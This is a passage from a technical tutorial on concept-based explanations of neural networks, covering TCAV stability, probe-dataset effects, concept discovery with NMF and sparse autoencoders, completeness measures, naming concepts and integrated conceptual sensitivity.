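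The researchers also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe level. This fits a known pattern of errors, in which the network often graded level 1 as level 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1. It is plausible that the network's reliance on the aneurysms caused the errors, but confirming this would require reducing that reliance and counting the errors again.

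### Random pictures and repeated runs

The CAV varies slightly between runs because each run uses new random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions and with the concept pictures held fixed, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Their experiments with images, tables, text and image–text models agree with this. The variance of the sensitivities of individual photographs falls at the same rate.

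In many of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline photographs, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign. Suppose that, of 200 zebra photographs, 100 have a clearly positive sensitivity, 60 have a clearly negative one and 40 are borderline. If the borderline photographs all flip together, the score can change from 0.7 in one run to 0.5 in the next, however precisely each run estimates the CAV.

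Averaging over $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$. If both outcomes are equally likely, the standard deviation in the example falls from 0.1 for a single run to 0.02 for the average of 25 runs. The average, 0.6, still does not show that a fifth of the zebras have no clear sensitivity to stripes either way.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of random pictures each to get a stable score, but as many random pictures as is practical to get a stable direction. A stable direction matters to someone who wants to steer a model by adding the CAV to its activations. They also suggest computing the CAV as the difference between the average activations of the two sets, which work they cite found to be about 46 times faster on average than fitting a logistic regression. The right numbers depend on the network and the layer, so users have to check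 the stability of their own results.

### Two collections of pictures for the same concept

Repeating the test with new random pictures can't reveal a problem with the concept pictures, because these stay the same. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations of one network based on two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The network classified photographs into 365 kinds of scenes, and both datasets had labels for objects and their parts.

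For 32 concepts that occurred in both datasets, the researchers computed one CAV from each dataset and measured the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08 (the paper gives 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a table), so the two directions for the same concept were nearly unrelated. Yet the CAVs detected their concepts well within their own datasets, with average scores of 92.0 and 88.1 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

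High accuracy shows that a CAV can detect the concept, but it doesn't guarantee the sign of the sensitivity, because two directions can separate the same pictures and still give sensitivities of opposite sign. Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.01. The directions $(1,\,0)$ and $(0.1,\,1)$ have a cosine of only 0.1, but they rank the pictures almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995. If the gradient of the class score is $(1,\,-1)$, the first direction gives a sensitivity of 1 and the second, before scaling to length 1, gives −0.9.

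The choice of dataset also affected other methods. Network Dissection labels each neuron with the concept that best matches the image regions where it is active. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons using ADE20k and again using Pascal, and found that 60 received very different labels (an appendix counts 69). One neuron was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. A neuron can respond to several concepts, but only seven of the 69 neurons in the appendix responded strongly to both of their labels.

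These differences are less surprising given what the datasets contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Bedroom pictures in Pascal often show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, whereas those in ADE20k show whole rooms. When the researchers fitted a simple model to predict the network's output from concept labels, "dog" was among the top concepts for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

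Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe pictures that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest keeping the network's features, retraining only its last layer on the probe pictures, and checking how often the new layer reproduces the original predictions. It did so 75.7% of the time for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. If even the network's own features can't reproduce its decisions from these pictures, a list of concept labels is unlikely to do better.

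The choice of images without the concept also matters. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The linear classifiers for these features were right only 50–65% of the time when the negative images were random skin images, and 60–75% of the time when experts had labelled the negative images as lacking the feature. But with the expert-labelled images, the CAV for regular vascular structures was more similar to the one for irregular vascular structures than to any other. The two concepts had the same negative images, so both CAVs may have represented vascular structures of any kind.

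The researchers concluded that nobody could interpret the TCAV scores, because the CAVs did not seem to represent the concepts they were labelled with. This problem was not apparent from the scores themselves, which were high for the irregular features in malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect, and often agreed across layers.

One way to catch such errors is to sort new pictures by their similarity to the CAV and look at both ends of the list. In the TCAV paper, for instance, the three striped pictures most similar to a CAV for "CEO" showed pinstripes, so the CAV had apparently come to represent business clothing.

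Someone could also tamper with the probe pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) found that small changes to the concept examples can make an irrelevant concept look important or hide a relevant one. An auditor should therefore collect the pictures independently of anyone with an interest in the result.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

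An explanation such as "this is a bathroom because it contains a bathtub" suggests that the network detects the bathtub first. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that this is usually possible. They used average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is, to measure how well classifiers detect concepts and classes. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above the others. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a standard probe dataset and 37.5% for the scenes these concepts are meant to explain. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

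One method explained the class "bathroom" with toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms. The researchers argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and they advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

The comparison somewhat favours the classes. The networks were trained to recognise those classes, while the concepts were detected by linear classifiers on top of fixed features, sometimes trained with little more than ten positive examples. A class can also be easier to detect than any of its parts. If five detectors are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms from several unreliable cues, and a concept that is hard to detect may still be part of a true explanation.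 Low detectability is still a good reason to doubt an explanation, especially one that depends on a single concept.

### Layers that disagree and concepts tied to a position

A user has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result, as it did for colour in the experiment with bars by Schrouff and colleagues. Nicolson and colleagues explain why CAVs from different layers rarely match. Two CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ would be equivalent if a step along $v_1$ in the earlier layer always produced a step along $v_2$ in the later one. If $g$ is the function that leads from the first layer to the second, this means

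$$g(a+v_1)=g(a)+v_2\quad\text{for every activation } a.$$

Between layers, many networks apply the function $\max(0,a)$, which sets negative numbers to zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 changes the result from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves it at 0, so no single $v_2$ fits both cases. The researchers prove more generally that a single $v_2$ works for every activation only if $g$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period exactly $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

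They then measured how often the layers disagree. For each concept and class, they took the share $p$ of layers in which the concept's TCAV score was above the average score of random CAVs, and computed $|2p-1|$, which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. For a network trained on ImageNet, the average was 0.868. Only 2.1% of the concept-class pairs split evenly, but 14% had a value of 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In one case, stripes favoured "tiger" in a late layer but seemed to have no influence in earlier ones, although CAVs detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested.

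Tests at different layers often give different results, so a result from one layer should not count as a result about the whole network. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because different layers may represent different aspects of a concept, and later layers are closer to the decision.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. In a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the image, the CAV contains one number per channel for every cell of the activation grid. Nicolson and colleagues compute its length at each grid position $(i,j)$,

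$$n_{ij}=\lVert v_{ij}\rVert,$$

and display the result as a map. When they used pictures with stripes only in certain places, the map was bright in those places and almost dark elsewhere. A user who wanted a CAV for "striped" would then have obtained one for something like "striped in the middle".

Such CAVs can be made deliberately to test whether a concept's position matters to a network. In a network trained to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left", TCAV scores were high for stripes on the left, but those for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from scores for random directions. When position is not part of the question, randomly flipping the probe pictures makes the CAVs less dependent on it. For the melanoma classifier, this improved the accuracy of CAVs for possible confounders such as black borders, although the maps remained lopsided.

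### Correlated concepts

If red things are usually triangles, a CAV for "red" may also point towards "triangle". Nicolson and colleagues tested this with artificial images of coloured shapes. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common in the training images, the CAVs for red and triangle had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, they became slightly similar, and when all triangles were red and nothing else was, they became almost identical. CAVs for colours that exclude each other often pointed in opposing directions, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

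In the version where only triangles could be red, the network had to detect striped triangles. The TCAV score for red was high, although colour was not part of the class definition. The researchers call this score misleading because the network recognised every striped triangle in the test set, whatever its colour. That shows red was not necessary for recognition, but the network could still have used it as extra evidence, since red reliably indicated a triangle. Recolouring the triangles and checking whether the class score changes would show whether it did.

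Real datasets contain many such correlations, so *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses all annotated concepts and the class label together. It first finds the combination of concepts and labels and the direction in latent space that vary together most strongly. It removes this pair from the data and repeats the search. It then divides the variance along each direction among the original concepts. Where concepts overlap, the one with the largest weight in the combination receives all the shared variance. The method also reports the share of variance unexplained by the concepts or the label, so the shares in every layer add up to 100%.

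One test of ICON used skin-cancer classifiers and inserted an artificial microscope lens into some melanoma images. In a network trained without this artifact, the artifact's ICON share in the last two layers stayed below 1% across image sets in which its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The share from a linear probe, which measures only how well activations predict a concept, rose to up to 12%, and two scores based on CAVs also stayed high. In networks trained with the artifact, its ICON share at the output grew to 43% as it became more common in the melanoma training images.

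In simulated data, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement. The researchers defined the true importance of a concept as its share of the layer's variance, which is also what ICON estimates, so this test favours their method. The skin-cancer experiment is stronger evidence because a network can't have learned to rely on an artifact that wasn't in its training data.

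Another network tested with ICON identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. A network retrained on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reached only 53.3%, close to chance. The drop supports ICON's explanation, although training on fewer scans may account for part of it.

ICON's rule for shared variance is a convention and can hide a concept that the network uses. Suppose a direction in latent space equals $0.6c_1+0.5c_2$, where both concepts have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The network weights them almost equally, but because $c_1$ comes first, it accounts for 92% of the variance, which leaves 8% for $c_2$. The method also assumes that concepts are represented linearly. In addition, a concept can account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. Rane and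 colleagues recommend tracking the shares through the layers to the output and confirming important findings with a separate test.

### A short protocol

The following steps assume that the user can read the network's activations and gradients.

1. Decide whether the question is about the concept in general or about the concept compared with close alternatives, and choose the negative pictures accordingly.
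2. Collect concept pictures from at least two sources that resemble the network's training data. Vary the object, background and position, and keep some pictures aside for testing.
3. Train CAVs in several layers, leaving out any layer that only linear operations follow. Drop CAVs that detect the concept poorly in the pictures kept aside. Nicolson and colleagues mostly required 90% accuracy.
4. Sort unfamiliar pictures by each CAV, compare it with the CAVs of related and opposite concepts, and map its length across the image. If it seems to represent something else, change the probe pictures before computing any scores.
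5. Compute the TCAV score over several runs with new random pictures, and compare it with scores for random directions. Report the mean and spread of the sensitivities as well, and correct for the number of concepts, classes and layers tested.
6. Repeat the test with the second source of concept pictures. If the sources or layers disagree about the direction of the effect, report the disagreement instead of an average.
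7. If annotations for correlated concepts exist, add an analysis such as ICON and report the unexplained share.
8. Finally, test the network on images in which the concept and the class come apart, such as zebras with their stripes edited out. Check that the editing itself doesn't affect the result by making a similar change that leaves the stripes intact.

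## Discovering concepts without labels

A test with concept activation vectors covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) searched a widely used image classifier for concepts without specifying any in advance. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training images they checked for this class, 48 contained a jersey.

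Most discovery methods cut images into patches, collect the network's activations for each patch, and search for recurring vectors. They then score how much each vector matters for the output and display the patches that match it best. Finally, a person or another model gives each vector a name.

### Clustering image segments

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, starts with about 50 images of one class. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments range from textures to object parts to whole objects. It then enlarges each segment to the network's input size and passes it through the network up to a late layer.

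K-means then groups the resulting vectors into clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. ACE discards segments far from their cluster's centre and treats each remaining cluster as a concept. The concept's segments replace the hand-collected pictures in a TCAV test, which measures the concept's importance.

The researchers applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. Removing the five most important concepts from images made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had classified correctly. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, so for those classes it apparently relies more on which concepts are present than on how they are arranged.

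ACE has two weaknesses that later methods try to fix. It has to surround irregularly shaped segments with filler, which may affect the activations. It also assigns each segment to only one cluster, even if the segment shows two concepts, such as a wheel on asphalt.

### One equation with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that ACE and its successors solve versions of the same problem. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row of $d$ activations for each of $n$ patches. The methods look for a concept dictionary $V$, whose $k$ rows are concept vectors, and a matrix $U$ of weights such that

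$$A\approx UV,\qquad\text{by minimising}\qquad \lVert A-UV\rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Row $i$ of $U$ describes patch $i$ as a weighted sum of concepts. The methods differ in the constraint they add.

| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, used in ACE | Each row of $U$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Every patch has exactly one concept |
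| Principal component analysis (PCA) | $VV^\top=I$ | Concepts are at right angles, and weights can be negative |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), used in ICE and CRAFT | $U\ge0$ and $V\ge0$ | Concepts can only add to one another |
| Sparse autoencoder | $U=\psi(A)$, with at most $K$ non-zero weights per row | A small network $\psi$ computes the weights, and few concepts are active at once |

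NMF can describe the patch with the wheel as 0.7 of "wheel" plus 0.4 of "asphalt", whereas K-means assigns it to only one of them. PCA always gives the smallest reconstruction error for a given number of concepts, but it may describe the patch as an average scene plus some "wheel" minus some "grass", which is harder to picture. PCA also finds directions in which the patches vary, so it can miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog.

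*A Holistic Approach* compares the three older methods on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for the last layer of a ResNet-50:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zero weights | Change when the data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

The last column shows how much the dictionary changes when it is learned from different subsets of the images, and lower is better. NMF reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, and its dictionary changes much less, which is a good reason to prefer NMF when the activations are non-negative.

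*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), an early method to use NMF for this purpose. Instead of using segments, ICE factorises the latent vectors from every position of the network's last activation grid. The method is "invertible" in that $UV$ can replace the original activations, so one can run the rest of the network on $UV$ and check whether the prediction changes. With 30 or more concepts per class, this replacement lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

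*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but on random rectangular crops. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so a crop is a less unusual input than a segment surrounded by filler. CRAFT takes its images from those the network assigned to a class, including misclassified ones, because it aims to explain the network's decisions rather than the labels. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which people clearing snow often wear.

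The *CRAFT* paper objects that ICE would treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems wrong for ICE as published, which pools the vectors from all positions before factorising them, so a single "grass" vector can represent both.

CRAFT also adds recursion. Late layers bring images of the same class close together, so several concepts may merge into an uninterpretable one. For such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights, collects their activations from an earlier layer and factorises those. A vague concept for "parachute" can then split into several clearer ones. *A Holistic Approach* found that the last layer did best on its measures of reconstruction and stability, but these don't measure whether people can interpret the concepts. One can therefore start at the last layer and move to earlier ones only for concepts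 that remain unclear.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the weights for an activation vector $a$ in one step,

$$u=\sigma(aW+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the $K$ largest. The dictionary $V$ then turns $u$ back into an approximation of $a$. Ordinary gradient descent can train both parts on hundreds of millions of activations in small batches. That makes SAEs practical for dictionaries with thousands of concepts that cover all classes at once, whereas ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually analyse one class at a time.

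### Scoring importance

A dictionary entry such as "grass" can help to reconstruct the activations for pictures of St Bernards even if the network doesn't need grass to recognise the dog, so each concept's importance has to be measured separately.

If only averaging and a linear layer follow the chosen layer, a concept's contribution is simple to calculate. Let $w$ be the class's weights in the linear layer and $\bar u_j$ the average weight of concept $j$ across the image. The concept contributes

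$$\bar u_j\,(v_j\cdot w)$$

to the class score. ICE uses this formula. The contributions do not quite add up to the network's score, because the part of the activations that $UV$ fails to reconstruct also contributes. An explanation should show this remainder as a separate item.

When nonlinear layers follow, CRAFT measures importance with total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept's weights by a random number $M_j$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The index of concept $i$ is

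$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. The numerator is the average variance that remains in the output when only concept $i$ can still change.

Suppose $Y=3M_1+M_2$. The first concept accounts for nine tenths of the variance, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If instead $Y=M_1M_2$, neither concept has any effect without the other, and both indices are $4/7$. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

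The index measures the size of an effect but not its direction. With $Y=-3M_1+M_2$, the indices are still 0.9 and 0.1, although the first concept now lowers the class score. A TCAV score records only the direction. One can avoid misreading either number by also setting each concept to zero and reporting how the output changes.

On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores. This supports the Sobol indices, but the test favors them because it changes concept weights in much the same way as calculating the indices does. There is little reason to use them at the penultimate layer, because *A Holistic Approach* proves that when only a linear layer follows, several simpler rules, including setting a concept to zero, give the best possible ranking on tests of this kind.

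### How much of the model the concepts recover

A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. Write the network as $f(x)=h(\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi$ produces the activations and $h$ the prediction. If $v(x)$ contains the concept scores and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness of the concepts is

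$$\eta=\frac{\max_g \operatorname{Acc}\bigl(h(g(v(x)))\bigr)-a_r}{\operatorname{Acc}(f(x))-a_r}.$$

In practice, the function $g$ is a small neural network trained to turn concept scores back into activations. A classifier of 200 bird species might have an accuracy of 80% with its original activations and 60% with those $g$ reconstructs from the concept scores alone. Chance accuracy is 0.5%, so completeness is $59.5/79.5$, or about 0.75.

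One missing concept can reduce the completeness score to zero. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of three independent properties are present, and each property occurs half the time. Knowing two of the properties doesn't help predict the answer, so two correct concepts out of three have a completeness of 0. Completeness is therefore a property of the whole list of concepts. To divide it among them, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, which average the increase in completeness from adding a concept over all possible orders of adding the concepts. In the example, each of the three concepts gets one third.

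Another discovery method trains the concept vectors to predict the class rather than reconstruct the activations. An extra term in the training objective encourages each concept to resemble its nearest patches and differ from the other concepts. Concepts found this way should be more relevant to the decision, but they may omit information that the network represents without using it to predict the class.

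A high completeness score can be misleading in two ways. First, the function $g$ may rely on leakage in the concept scores. Second, the formula compares accuracies, not individual predictions. If the network and its reconstruction are each right on 80% of the images but are wrong on different ones, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 40% of the images.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid the second problem by comparing outputs image by image. They define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over the inputs. The reconstruction error (RE) is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and the fidelity error (FE) is the resulting difference in the network's output. The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest output error that any function of the concepts could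 achieve. If the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the activations, then

$$\text{MCE}\le\text{FE}\le L\cdot\text{RE}.$$

A good reconstruction therefore guarantees good fidelity, but fidelity can also be good when the reconstruction is poor. Suppose the activations are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ and the class score is the first number. A dictionary that contains only $(1,0)$ loses the second number. The reconstruction error is about 1.6, but the fidelity error is zero. Anyone who wants to explain a particular output should measure fidelity directly.

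### Two exact dictionaries for the same activations

Even perfect reconstruction does not determine the concepts. The same two activations, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, can be written as

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}
=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}}_{U}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{V}
=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{U}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}}_{V}.$$

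The first dictionary contains the concepts $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so both patches are mixtures of them. The second contains $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so each patch is a pure example of one concept. All weights are non-negative in both cases.

The two dictionaries also give different explanations. If the class score is again the first number, the patches score 2 and 1. The first dictionary explains both scores by the same concept, $(1,0)$, and $(0,1)$ contributes to neither. The second explains each score by a different concept, $(2,1)$ for the first patch and $(1,2)$ for the second. Both explanations reproduce the network exactly, so no measure of reconstruction, fidelity or completeness can distinguish them.

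More data can help to choose between the dictionaries. If a third patch has the activation $(1,0)$, the second dictionary could rebuild it only with a negative weight, which NMF does not allow. An additional constraint can also determine the choice. Allowing only one active concept per patch selects the second dictionary, but the network may not be organised that way. Identifiability theory gives the conditions under which such a choice recovers the true factors, but researchers can rarely verify them for a trained network.

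The discovered concepts can also vary because the algorithms for NMF and SAEs start from an initial guess and improve it step by step. Different initial guesses can lead to different solutions, even when one solution is slightly better than the others.

### Stability across training runs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how much SAE dictionaries change when only the random seed does. They scale all concept vectors to length 1 and pair the concepts of two dictionaries $V$ and $V'$ so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall:

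$$\text{Stability}(V,V')=\max_{\pi}\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_j\cdot v'_{\pi(j)}.$$

Here $\pi$ assigns each concept a partner in the other dictionary (the match may also reverse a vector's sign). The score is the average cosine between partners, so it is 1 if every concept matches its partner exactly. The table gives results for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts from DINOv2. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of NMF for activations that can be negative.

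| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with a penalty on the weights | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as roughly half of the concepts returning and the other half being new. But stability is an average, and it would be the same if every concept had turned by about 57°. Half of the concepts would be safe to keep in the first case, but none in the second. Looking at the similarity of each pair of concepts across runs would help distinguish the two cases. For "rabbit", the closest match in another run to one run's second most important concept had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

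Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect. Fel and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work, including Paulo and Belrose's 2025 study of SAEs. The runs still agree more than they would by chance, since two sets of 2,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768-dimensional latent space would score only about 0.1. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, for example if two dictionaries divide the same ring of hues into different arcs.

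Their remedy is to tie the dictionary to the data. In an archetypal SAE, every concept is a weighted average of real activations. To keep the calculation manageable, the method first summarises the activations by 32,000 K-means centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. The relaxed version in the table also allows a small deviation $\Lambda$:

$$V=WC+\Lambda,\qquad W\ge0,\quad\text{each row of }W\text{ sums to }1,\quad \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2\le\delta.$$

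In the example with two patches, the weighted averages of $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ all lie on the line segment between them. Only the endpoints can rebuild both patches with non-negative weights, so the strict constraint selects the second dictionary. This makes the answer stable, but it may still be wrong. If every photograph in a collection shows both grass and sky in varying amounts, no average of them is pure "grass", so the archetypal dictionary would contain the same two mixtures every time.

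The improvement from 0.542 to 0.927 may also overstate how much more the data determine the concepts. The published pseudocode starts each concept at one of the K-means centres. If all runs use the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary, and a fair comparison would start the ordinary SAE there too. The three most stable dictionaries in the table are also concentrated in few directions. Their stable rank, which is lower for more concentrated dictionaries, is between 5 and 7, compared with 87 and 142 for the two ordinary SAEs. When concepts resemble one another, each is easier to match with a close partner, even one that represents something different. Pairing the concepts at random and computing the same average would show how much of the score comes from this resemblance.

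Fel and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries recover known concepts. They made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each dictionary exactly as many concepts as there were objects in the set. A concept counted as correct for a collage if thresholding its weight correctly indicated whether a given object was present. With ResNet-50 activations, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 96.0% of the time and the TopK SAE 81.5%. Always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is less impressive than it looks. This test is better evidence for the archetypal constraint than the stability score, though in real use nobody knows the right number of concepts.

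The safest course currently is to train several dictionaries, report only the concepts that appear in most of them, and state what share of the output the other concepts account for. A concept that appears in every dictionary is stable, but it still has to be named.

### Naming a concept and testing the name

Researchers usually name a concept by looking at the patches with the highest weights and describing what they have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each of ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word for the concept or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the patches, but they lead to different predictions about whether the concept is present in a picture of somebody seen from behind.

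A concept's name can be too narrow or too broad. If the top patches all show tigers, "tiger stripes" seems right, although the vector may respond almost as strongly to zebras and striped shirts. Conversely, a concept called "wheel" may respond only to wheels with shiny hubcaps. Top patches may not reveal either error, since they show only the strongest responses. They can also share more than one property, so the ambiguity between red and round that Poché and colleagues describe can arise here too.

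Testing a name requires patches that played no part in choosing it. They should come from the whole range of weights, including zero, and whoever labels them shouldn't see the weights. Suppose that a concept has the name "striped" and that people check a sample from each band of 10,000 new patches:

| Band of concept weights | Patches in the band | Share with stripes | Estimated striped patches |
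|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 100 | 96% | 96 |
| Next 9% | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Next 40% | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
| Lowest 50%, all zero | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |

The name fits almost every patch in the top band, but that band contains only about 8% of the striped patches, and 40% of the patches in the second band have no stripes. The concept must also respond to something else, perhaps fences or fine grids, so the next step is to look at the patches without stripes and revise the name. The revised name must be tested on new patches, because the old ones were used to choose it.

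The middle bands matter because a typical photograph is more likely to fall in them than in the top 1%. If "striped" contributes to a decision with a moderate weight, the name's accuracy among the top patches is weak evidence that it fits in that case. Someone who can't find a name that fits the middle bands can use the original name only for high weights and leave lower ones unnamed.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes a way to automatically label several levels of a neuron's activation instead of only the highest. It divides the activations into five ranges with K-means and finds a label for each range. Using more than five ranges mostly repeated the same labels. The same procedure could be applied to the weights of a discovered concept.

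Automatic naming saves work but introduces its own errors. Network Dissection and methods based on image–text models can assign names only from the vocabulary they are given, and a method that always returns the best match will name even a meaningless vector. The name can also change with the probe dataset, as it often did with Network Dissection. An automatic name is best treated as a first guess and tested on new patches in the same way as a name proposed by a person. The labels for that test should come from people or a different model, because a model that mistakes fences for stripes will make the same error when proposing the name and when checking it.

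## Joining the explanation of one decision to the explanation of the model

Even if a concept has a well-tested name, so that readers know what it means, it may not explain both single decisions and whole classes. Explaining both is the main promise of prototypes and concepts. Some models do this exactly, and several methods do it approximately for ordinary networks.

### Where the link is exact

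If a linear output layer follows the concepts or prototypes, every class score is a sum of weights times activations. Because the weights are the same for all images, the difference between one image and the average of its class also splits exactly by concept:

$$\text{score}_c(x)-\overline{\text{score}}_c=\sum_j w_{jc}\,\bigl(s_j(x)-\bar s_j\bigr).$$

The bars mark averages over the images of class $c$.

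For the flicker whose spotted belly was in shadow, the bottleneck model scored "red crown" 0.2, "spotted belly" 0.1 and "black-and-white back" 0.3. With weights of −1, 3 and −1, the flicker's total was −0.2. If these concepts average 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in flicker photographs, the average total is 2.2. The photograph then falls short by 2.4 points, and the belly accounts for 2.1 of them. The same arithmetic works for ProtoPNet, with each prototype's highest similarity in place of a concept score.

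Weights and average contributions are different global explanations. A concept with a weight of 10 that appears in one photograph in a thousand adds almost nothing on average, but it can determine the outcome for that photograph. Both are worth reporting, because the weights apply to any image, whereas the averages describe one collection of images.

The sum does not explain the backbone. Two backbones could both score "spotted belly" 0.1, one based on the belly and the other based on the branch below it, and the explanations would be identical. The sum is exact only for class scores, not for probabilities, which also depend on the other classes' scores.

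### Measuring a concept along a path

Most networks have no layer of named concepts, and TCAV does not measure how much a concept already in the image contributed. Schrouff and colleagues address this by combining CAVs with an attribution method called integrated gradients. Integrated gradients compares an input with an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, and averages the gradients along the straight path between them.

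Let $a$ be the activations for an image, $a'$ those for the baseline, $v$ the CAV scaled to length 1, and $h_k$ the part of the network that computes the output for class $k$. Their measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), is

$$\text{ICS}=(a-a')\cdot v\;\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\bigl(a'+\alpha(a-a')\bigr)\cdot v\;d\alpha.$$

The first factor is the distance from the baseline to the image in the concept's direction. The integral is the average sensitivity to the concept along the path from one to the other.

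Suppose a zebra photograph lies 3 units from the baseline in the striped direction. The zebra probability rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over the first 2 units and then stays flat. The sensitivity at the photograph itself is zero, so TCAV would show no positive effect. The average sensitivity along the path is $0.8/3$, and multiplying by 3 gives an ICS of 0.8, which equals the whole rise in probability.

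The choice of baseline changes the result. Besides black and white images, Schrouff and colleagues tried baselines that take away some of the concept itself, $a'=a-\lambda v$. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{ICS}=h_k(a)-h_k(a-\lambda v),$$

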